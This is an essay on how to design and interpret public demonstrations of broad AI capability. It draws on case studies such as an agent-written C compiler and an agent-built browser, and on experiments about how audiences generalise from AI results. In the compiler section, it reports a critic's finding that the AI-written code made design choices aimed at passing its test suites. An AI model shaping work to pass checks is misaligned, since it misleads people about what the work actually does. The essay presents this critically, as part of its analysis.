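# Designing public demonstrations of broad AI capability

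## What one feat shows and what breadth adds

A public demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI) shows people who did not build a system how it performs on selected tasks. Companies and researchers stage demonstrations to inform or persuade an audience. Chess matches between programs and grandmasters served this purpose in the 1990s, long before today's chatbots. Most demonstrators still choose one striking feat. Even a genuine feat can leave the audience with almost no idea what else the system can do. Showing broad ability requires a range of different tasks and a clear statement of what success on them would mean.

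A demonstration differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, usually applied by a computer. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a benchmark can include only tasks that are precisely specified and automatically checkable, and that developers can train their models on exactly such tasks. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model does messier work. A score may also understate a model's ability, for instance when an agent (a system that acts on its own, by running programs or filling in web forms) fails only because it can't pass a website's check for human users.

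An audience at an AI demonstration always watches a system, which combines a model (the trained network) with a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions). The scaffold can matter a great deal. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, first let its agents organise themselves through a shared file in which each agent claimed its next task. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then split them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. After that, hundreds could work on one project.

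"It can do this" is also ambiguous, because it can be a claim about a system's ceiling, its typical performance or its consistency. Statements about a delivery driver illustrate the difference. "She once backed a lorry down that alley" is a ceiling claim, meaning that she can do it at least once, in favourable conditions. "She delivers nine parcels in ten on time, across the whole city" is a typical-performance claim, because it gives a success rate and the range of work that the rate covers. "She stops at every red light, at night and in the rain too" is a consistency claim, meaning that she succeeds every time, on repeats and on close variants of the same task.

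One film of the lorry in the alley is enough to prove the ceiling claim, even if she scraped the wall on ten earlier attempts. Supporting the claim about nine parcels in ten requires following a fair sample of her deliveries. A single lapse refutes the claim about traffic lights, which no number of correct stops fully proves.

### What a single success proves

One success proves that the system can do the task. Kapoor and colleagues value such best-case results because what a system can do today at great expense may soon be cheap and common, and early notice gives institutions time to prepare. But we learn very little from one success about how often the system succeeds, especially if outsiders don't know how many attempts came before it. If a system succeeds 5% of the time and its makers try 50 times, the chance that they get at least one success to film is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

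A single feat, even an undisputed one, doesn't show how broad a system's abilities are. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. The match showed that a machine could beat the best human chess player, but Deep Blue did nothing except play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that "artificial general intelligence" became a popular term partly in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, among people who wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, objects in the same article that the term dismissed useful work, since narrow goals such as game-playing later helped the whole field advance. They can both be right, because a narrow feat may matter enormously to research and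 still be poor evidence of broad ability.

The most famous recent feat is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude, the company's AI model, and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

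The proof could hardly be a higher ceiling result, but it is less clear whose ceiling it shows. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof shows what Claude achieved with a specialist who had felt drawn to the problem since his student days, not what it would do with a novice or alone. The proof also does not test the related skill of explaining the result. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

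Highly capable models can still make odd mistakes. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, a strong OpenAI model of that spring, still regularly missed one question from a set of school arithmetic problems, when the leading models had little left to gain on a well-known test of graduate-level science. The question is something of a trick, and people get it wrong too. The article's author doubts that such slips matter much in longer work, where a system can catch its own mistakes. That seems a fair guess about practical use, but the slips would still disprove a claim that the model is consistently right on school arithmetic.

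### What more tasks add

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as E[*f*(*t*)], its expected score on a task *t* drawn from a probability distribution *Q*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and *Q* sets how much each kind of task counts. A feat gives the value of *f* for one task, which the demonstrator picked, quite possibly because the model scored high on it. Adding tasks gives more values. It also forces the demonstrator to specify *Q*, and most of the argument about "broad" ability is over which tasks should count and how much.

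The average alone is not enough, because it can hide which tasks a system fails. A system that gets everything right on half the kinds of task and nothing right on the rest averages 0.5, and so does one that gets half the tasks of every kind right, but they suit different jobs. Dhar and colleagues point out that, of two systems with equal averages, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They sensibly want evaluators to look at the whole curve of success against difficulty.

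They also propose a single figure for generality, the reciprocal of how widely a system's successes spread along the difficulty scale. This is harder to use because it can only compare systems of similar strength. If a system solves everything up to difficulty *a* and nothing beyond, their formula gives a squared spread of *a*³/12, so doubling *a* makes the system much stronger but cuts its generality figure by a factor of about 2.8. A plain list of results by kind of task is better for a public audience.

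### A compiler and a browser

Two software projects from early 2026 show how a demonstration can work and still end in a quarrel over what it demonstrated.

The first was a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable copy of Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture test" of GCC, the standard free C compiler.

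Claude wrote the code, while Carlini found test suites, wrote checking programs and watched for mistakes that called for new tests. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a harness that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. He was also candid about the compiler's weaknesses. It needed GCC for one stage of starting up Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. Even with every optimisation switched off, GCC produced faster code. Carlini also reported that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could pass large test suites but could not compile any real large program. Reporting failures like these makes the success much easier to interpret, and few demonstrators do it.

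Users found more problems after the release. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) recounts that within hours somebody reported that the example in the project's own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", did not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler was looking in the wrong place for two standard files. The article also reports separate tests. When the compiler was used to build SQLite, a widely used database program, the result gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run 42 database operations, against about ten seconds for a copy built by GCC without optimisation. On Linux itself, the compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linking step then failed with about 40,000 undefined references. This conflicts with Carlini's bootable Linux. His use of GCC's assembler and linker may explain the difference, though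 *CCC vs GCC* attributes the failure to faulty entries in the compiler's output.

*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) describes two immediate reactions to the project. Some people saw a great feat of autonomous engineering, while others saw a solved problem with abundant examples in the training data and a compiler that still relied on GCC. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the GCC rival Clang, called the project a milestone and compared the result to an early effort by a strong team of undergraduates. He also found design choices aimed at passing the tests and doubted that the compiler would cope well with programs beyond them. Breadth is therefore a question even within a single feat. Claude can write a compiler that passes these tests, but the evidence leans against the much larger claim that the model used here can write one for whatever C programs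 people bring.

Cursor's project was a web browser called FastRender. According to Lin, hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that the browser "kind of works", and that the post drew more than 6 million views. But embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, got 34 errors when trying to run it, then checked 100 earlier versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly.

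A few days later Cursor added instructions for building the browser, and the developer Simon Willison used them to get it running. He writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that the pages he loaded were legible and mostly correct, with unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign on Google's home page. He was very impressed, having predicted a browser of about this quality for 2029.

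Lin gave some background in an interview that Willison (2026) published on 23 January as *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. At the peak, about 2,000 agents had run at once. The agents had disabled JavaScript, the language behind the interactive parts of web pages, while they were still writing support for it. They had also used an existing library for some of the page layout, which weakens the "from scratch" claim. Lin had let agents save versions with small errors, because making every version compile would have slowed the whole swarm down. That explains at least some of what embedding-shapes had found, but the explanation became public a week after the complaint.

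The feat also did not show that building a browser requires a swarm of agents. Before the end of the month, embedding-shapes had built one with a single agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, and Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found it very impressive too.

Competent people looking at the same code disagreed sharply because, according to Kapoor and colleagues, neither project clearly specified what it was measuring. Both projects were very impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined job, but much less impressive as software for people to use. Carlini wanted to find the limits of what models "can just barely achieve today", and Lin wanted to see how far agents could get on projects that take human teams months. But neither set a standard for a usable product or said at the outset that usability was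 not a goal. Lin told Willison that Cursor had never meant the browser to be usable, but put this in writing, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, only after the reaction to the first post.

The explanation covers most of the quarrel, but not whether the January code compiled. That was a question of fact, and a better-worded aim would not have made the code compile. As a minimum, embedding-shapes reasonably proposed that the browser should compile on a supported set of tools and display a trivial web page.

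### Writing the claim down

A demonstrator can prevent much of this by writing one sentence before the first run that states which system will do which range of tasks, to what standard, with what help, and how often. The table gives two examples. The narrow claim is Carlini's result, and the broad claim and its numbers are invented.

| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | Claude Opus 4.6, as 16 parallel agents in Carlini's scaffold | One named model and scaffold, the same versions for every task |
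| Which range of tasks | Writing one C compiler | Office work of 20 kinds on a published list, from tax forms to travel plans, with the tasks drawn by lot |
| What standard | It builds a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of GCC's torture test | A person who does this work for a living would accept the result unchanged |
| What help | Carlini's tests and harness; GCC for part of the start-up code, for assembling and for linking; no internet | Passwords and logins only; no hints once a run has begun |
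| How often | Once, over two weeks | In at least 70% of runs overall and at least half the runs of each kind, with three runs per task |

The narrow version is a claim about the system's best performance, and one good run supports it. The report that "Hello world" failed to compile is right about the compiler but does not contradict that claim. The broad version is a claim about typical performance, which no single feat could support. Two of its entries are easy to leave out, the fixed versions in the first row and the minimum for each kind of work in the last. If the demonstrators tune a new scaffold for each kind of task, they have shown 20 specialised systems rather than one general system. Without the minimum, a system could reach 70% overall while failing every tax form.

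## What audiences conclude from the tasks they see

People who watch a system do five tasks form opinions about thousands of tasks they did not see, even when the presenters word their claims carefully. They tend to reason as they would about a person. If a stranger solves a hard integral at a blackboard, we can safely assume that she can add up a restaurant bill, because many human skills rest on general capacities that carry over between tasks. A model's skills may not be connected in the same way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes how the same inference goes wrong with AI and calls the mistake a fallacy of composition. For example, a model that is good at spotting pneumonia on chest scans may look like a good general diagnostician and yet do badly on rarer diseases or on scans from different patients.

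### Judging a machine by what people find hard

When we judge people's ability, some results are much more informative than others. Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils solve 60% of hard problems and 99% of easy ones, while weak pupils solve 10% and 80%. A pupil who solves a hard problem then has an 86% chance of being strong, since 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.86. Solving an easy problem raises the chance only from 50% to 55%. A pupil who fails a hard problem still has a 31% chance of being strong, but one who fails an easy problem has only a 5% chance. So a teacher is right to pay most attention to successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones.

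In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suspected that people judge AI in the same way, a habit they call human projection. In their model, a person estimates a task's difficulty for an AI as λ*H* + (1 − λ)*A*, where *H* is the task's difficulty for people and *A* is its actual difficulty for the AI. The weight λ runs from 0, where the person judges the AI correctly, to 1, where the person assumes that it struggles where people struggle.

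To test this, they needed tasks on which *H* and *A* differed. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its mistakes were almost unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could solve, and about the same share of those that hardly anyone could.

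Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had answered each one correctly. Accurate estimates earned a small payment. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate was flat. People therefore expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. The estimates for a person fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%. Participants did not treat ChatGPT exactly like a person, but they expected both to do worse on harder problems.

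Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how one visible result changes expectations. They told participants whether ChatGPT had solved a problem from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, then asked them to revise their estimate for a different problem. A success on a hard problem raised the estimate more than a success on an easy one, by about 13 percentage points as read from their regression. A failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one, by about 5 points. Neither difference was justified for this model and these problems. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar result by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate if it made its errors on tasks labelled "easy" rather than "difficult" or "impossible".

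ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and a current model would probably get nearly all of these problems right. But the finding is about people, so it matters as long as some tasks are easy for us and hard for machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes leading systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. The participants gave their estimates in December 2023, though, and people who have since used chatbots for three years may project less.

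The result means that a single spectacular feat in a demonstration leads viewers to believe the system is more capable than the feat justifies. Viewers who see a system prove a theorem will assume, without being told, that it can also do arithmetic.

### Deciding what to hand over

Wrong expectations do the most harm when people decide which work to give a machine. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux created two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the grade-school set and 23% of the high-school set, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw after each whether their choice had succeeded. Then they decided whether people or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

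For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced its answers as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", and their instructions contained no human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to choose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

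Projection explains the mistake quite well. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more capable than people, and so that it must also beat them on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, a sensible division of tasks between people and AI is never stable, and the user ends up giving the AI either all of the tasks or none.

The evidence on framing is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. An earlier, larger sample of 309 people showed the same fall in over-adoption but no rise in the share who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets by school level the second time because they think many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder. The black-box framing also lowered expectations of the AI overall, which explains part, but not all, of its effect. The mistake did little harm here, since giving all 20 final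 problems to the AI yields 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. The same error would do far more harm with, say, medical advice.

Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on ParentData.org, gives mostly very useful answers but sometimes misunderstands what a parent has asked. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real misunderstandings that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install it is useless but understandable, whereas advice on baby food is baffling. Of the 451 parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to Dewey rather than to some parenting articles, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw the stranger ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3%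 of the second went on to use the chatbot. An odd mistake might well be a sign of deeper trouble in a person, but it was a poor guide to the rest of Dewey's answers.

### Why a better model can serve people worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences over a much wider range of subjects. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They gathered 18,972 generalisations over 79 tasks, including law, literature, arithmetic and logic puzzles, from two standard benchmarks.

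For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. The statistical model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the survey answers predicts, for instance, that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not raise anyone's confidence in an AI's arithmetic. This is encouraging for anyone planning a broad demonstration, because it suggests that audiences do not simply assume breadth and can learn something from tasks in a new area. People generalise much more readily between questions that look related, but they are often wrong when they do. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B, an open model of the time, correctly work out a quantity in an economics question became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

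Such errors can make a more capable model worse to rely on. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, but sees the second handle multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user has ten questions of each kind, the first model gives ten right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gives twenty right and ten wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet the user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

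They then estimated how well eight real models would perform if people relied on each one wherever they expected it to succeed. When users needed to be only 50% confident, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were so serious that users needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. These two scores are very close, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs, not on people using the models. The ranking therefore deserves less weight than the mechanism behind it, which requires only that a user generalise too far.

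### How much breadth an audience takes in

An audience usually watches one system do several tasks in a row. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. If someone's confidence after one task was 10 points higher, their initial confidence in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks had nothing in common. Vafa and colleagues found little carry-over between unrelated questions, perhaps because their participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model and could not form a general impression of it. A staged demonstration is closer to the first study. An early success or failure will probably affect how the audience sees later tasks, so demonstrators should not save all the weak results for the end.

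Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of displayed breadth in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about Covid vaccines. Users were randomly assigned an assistant that only summarised the post or one that also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Those who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, and the effect was large, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent or trustworthy. A short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output made no reliable difference either.

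That is roughly what an honest demonstrator should want, since viewers noticed the breadth without becoming more gullible. But they saw only three small tasks on one web page, and the researchers had prepared all the outputs beforehand. Viewers who watch a system file a tax return, design a bridge and translate a poem might draw much bolder conclusions.

### Whether demonstrations change minds

Many demonstrators want more than an accurate impression. They want sceptics to take AI, or its dangers, more seriously.

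Some sceptics will probably remain unconvinced. Someone who understands how these systems work can look at the training data and instructions behind almost any result and conclude that the system was bound to produce it. Even people who could not have predicted the result may find it obvious afterwards. People who see nothing surprising in a result have no reason to change their minds. Some people reacted to Carlini's compiler in this way.

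One defense of a demonstration that does not surprise experts is that they lose nothing by it, while the less expert viewers it was meant for may learn a lot. This defense works best when the demonstrator can quote real people who said AI could not do the task.

Even if past demonstrations were too weak, a dramatic enough one could plausibly persuade almost anyone who doubts AI's capability. ChatGPT's release seems to have changed many minds. Such a demonstration is much less likely to persuade people who accept that AI will be very capable but trust companies and governments to handle it sensibly, because they disagree with the demonstrator about institutions, and a display of skill provides no evidence about those.

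Some sceptics will say in advance which result would change their minds. A demonstrator should ask sceptics to do this before choosing the tasks. Asking takes a few emails, and a sceptic who has named a result beforehand will find it hard to call it obvious later.

Seeing what AI can do does not necessarily alarm people. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The other 537 did the same tasks without it. On average, the ChatGPT users saw no greater risk to their own jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial,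 and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. The researchers had predicted that the users would worry more about their jobs and turn against AI.

The average combines different results for women and men. Among women, the share who feared losing their job to someone better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while among men it was 8% and 10%. ChatGPT users also became more supportive of government retraining programmes, perhaps because they expected other people to need retraining.

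This experiment was randomised, but it tested the effect of using a system rather than watching one. All the participants already had accounts, which probably reduced any surprise, and help with an email is a modest demonstration by today's standards. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to raise concern about AI by showing that it is useful, because people who find a tool useful may like it more.

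The effect of argument on an audience can look larger than it is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares argued that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 54 did not change their estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the mean rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the wide answer bands exaggerate that shift. Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

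The survey cannot show that the event caused the change, because it had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, about half of them are missing from the matched results, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

People can also change their answers simply because they are asked the same question twice. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which people estimated the risk from AI, read a short argument and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. One of the arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and its results were much like those of the real arguments. In an earlier, smaller round that also listed counterarguments, three times as many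 people lowered their estimate as raised it. A comparison group at Harvard would have shown how much of the shift there came from asking the question twice. Even then, the result would have measured the effect of a talk and a discussion, since nobody at the event demonstrated an AI system.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to watch a staged demonstration of AI capability and others to watch something else. The study by Mao and colleagues comes closest. Such a trial would not be hard to run. Half the participants would watch the demonstration and half an unrelated film of the same length, and everyone would then predict how the system does on tasks that neither group had seen. Comparing the predictions with the system's real results would show whether the demonstration had made people better informed or only more impressed. Mao and colleagues paid each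 participant $6.50, so a trial with 300 people would cost about $2,000 in payments, a tenth of what Carlini's compiler cost to write, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

### Designing for what people will infer

Until someone runs such a trial, demonstrators must rely on the experiments on how people generalise. Those experiments support three practical rules, some more strongly than others.

The best-supported approach is to pair hard tasks with easy ones of the same type. Viewers who see a system solve an olympiad geometry problem will assume it can also do school geometry, so the demonstration should include school geometry. The result will either give viewers some evidence for their assumption or show them a weakness they would not have guessed from the olympiad problem. The easy tasks need to be chosen as carefully as the hard ones, because a demonstrator who picks only tasks the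 system is known to pass is showing another success without testing the assumption.

Demonstrators should also show failures and state how often they happen on each kind of task. Leaving failures out makes people expect too much, but a clip of one silly mistake can make them expect too little, as Dewey's baffling answers did. "It got 38 of these 40 sums right, and here is one of the two it got wrong" shows viewers a mistake and how common such mistakes are. Demonstrators should not leave the audience to work out the rate, because in the delegation experiment people watched 60 results and a third of the Morgan group still delegated everything to the AI.

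Viewers can't tell from a red cross on a screen why a system failed, so it helps to explain the reason, if anyone knows it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstood the wording, even though she has the ability the test is meant to measure. A model may likewise fail because it could not give its answer in the required format.

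The case for avoiding needless human-like framing is weaker. It rests mainly on the Morgan experiment, which changed the name, logo, typing effect and wording at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found almost no effect from wording alone. In their experiment with 815 participants, people read articles about AI written in either human-like or neutral terms, and their views on matters such as job losses and human control hardly differed afterwards. A separate set of articles about the dangers of AI did shift opinions, so the survey could detect a change.

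The two results are compatible because Hou and colleagues asked about AI's place in society, not which tasks a system would get right. The rule is also usually easy to follow. A demonstrator can leave out the first name, the face and the simulated typing, and can write "the system gave a wrong answer" instead of "it got confused", though a system that has to book a table by telephone still needs a voice.

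## Choosing a varied set of tasks

The choice of tasks largely determines the result of a demonstration, so a claim of broad ability needs a selection method that leaves the demonstrator little room to pick favourable tasks. The method starts with a task frame, the written list or classification from which tasks are drawn, such as a government register of occupations. The demonstrator divides the frame into task families, groups of similar tasks such as tax forms or geometry problems, and draws tasks from every family by a rule published beforehand. Finally, the demonstrator checks the selection for gaps and replaces any task the system may have been exposed to before.

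### Why hand-picked tasks mislead

If a system always succeeds on 60 of the 100 tasks in a frame and always fails on the other 40, demonstrators can try all 100 in private, choose ten that worked and repeat them in public, where all ten will succeed. If they had instead drawn ten at random, about six would have succeeded on average. The number would usually be between four and eight, and all ten would succeed in only about one draw in 230.

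The public runs may be fair, but the score is still misleading because the bias entered when the tasks were chosen, before the first run. An observer could confirm that nobody gave the system a hint or a second try and still have no way of detecting this bias. The ten successes would have looked the same if the system could do only those ten tasks, so they provide almost no evidence about the other 90.

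Demonstrators can get much the same result without any private trials, because people who have worked with a system for months know what it is good at. If their hunches are right nine times in ten, the system will succeed on about nine out of ten of the tasks they choose, perhaps without their noticing the bias. Discarding tasks afterwards is just as bad. A random draw of 15 tasks would give about nine successes and six failures, and demonstrators who throw out five of the failures as "badly worded" can again report nine out of ten.

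None of this matters for a ceiling claim such as Carlini's, which needs only one success. But if ten hand-picked feats appear under a title like "What our system can do", viewers will mistake them for a representative sample.

### Lists of human abilities

Psychologists have studied for more than a century which human abilities go together, and their lists can be used to choose varied tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and counts each for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability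 breaks down into narrower skills that would work well as task families. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but the breakdown shows why a framework is useful for choosing tasks. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Someone choosing tasks by instinct would probably include equations and essays, but might never think to test memory by telling the system a story on Monday and asking about it on Friday.

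Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% and still be useless for many purposes if the missing 10% was memory. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable, and changing them can greatly affect the score. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 74%.

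The list deliberately leaves out movement and touch, and its sample questions are specific to English. It also leaves out professional know-how, so a high score would not show that a system can do any particular job.

Google DeepMind published a different list of ten faculties in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. This list does include controlling a body or a robot, under generation.

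Burnell and colleagues also set stricter requirements for the tasks themselves. Each task should isolate one faculty, stay private until the test and pass an outside audit. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and come in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score by itself. Few existing tests meet this standard. Large gaps remain for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing evaluations. A demonstrator who adopts this framework should expect to write many of the tasks from scratch.

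It is also hard to tell which ability a task tests. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history question meant to test memory. If the system can search the internet, the question tests searching instead. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if its users paste everything it needs into each conversation. That may be good enough in practice, but the demonstrator should then claim that the system can do the work, not that it remembers.

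### Paid work

Most viewers care less about working memory than about whether AI can do their job. OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around that question. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector, they chose about five occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met this condition if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks.

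That gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation, and matched each task to the US Department of Labor's description of what the occupation involves. The average task takes a skilled person about seven hours. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, an average over all the tasks counts each occupation equally, however many people work in it.

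GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised commercial software or conversation with other people. Every task comes with full instructions, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They ruled out work that needs physical labour, such as local photography; work that nobody can judge until months later, such as improving a site's search ranking; and work that their online grading platform could not easily show, such as back-end programming. That left 43 categories. They hired 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average,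 and removed projects that were incomplete or required talking to the client. This left 240 projects, in 23 of the categories, out of the 550 they collected at first and some they found elsewhere. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours.

*GDPVAL* and the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both cover paid work on a computer, yet they give very different impressions of the same model. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives a 70.9% win rate against professionals for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In Scale Labs' public results table for RLI, GPT-5.2 completes 2.5% of projects as well as the freelancer did. Part of the gap must come from differences in software and grading, but RLI's projects are also much longer and include a lot of 3D modelling, video, architecture and audio. An honest demonstrator could have used *GDPVAL* to show that AI was ready for office work, or RLI to show that it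 was far from ready.

Scores have risen since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice the score of the next best model. For GDPval, the latest ranking is Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with a chess-style rating of 1866. The next two models are within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. This ranking compares models only with one another, so an audience can't use it to judge how any of them compares with a professional.

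Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

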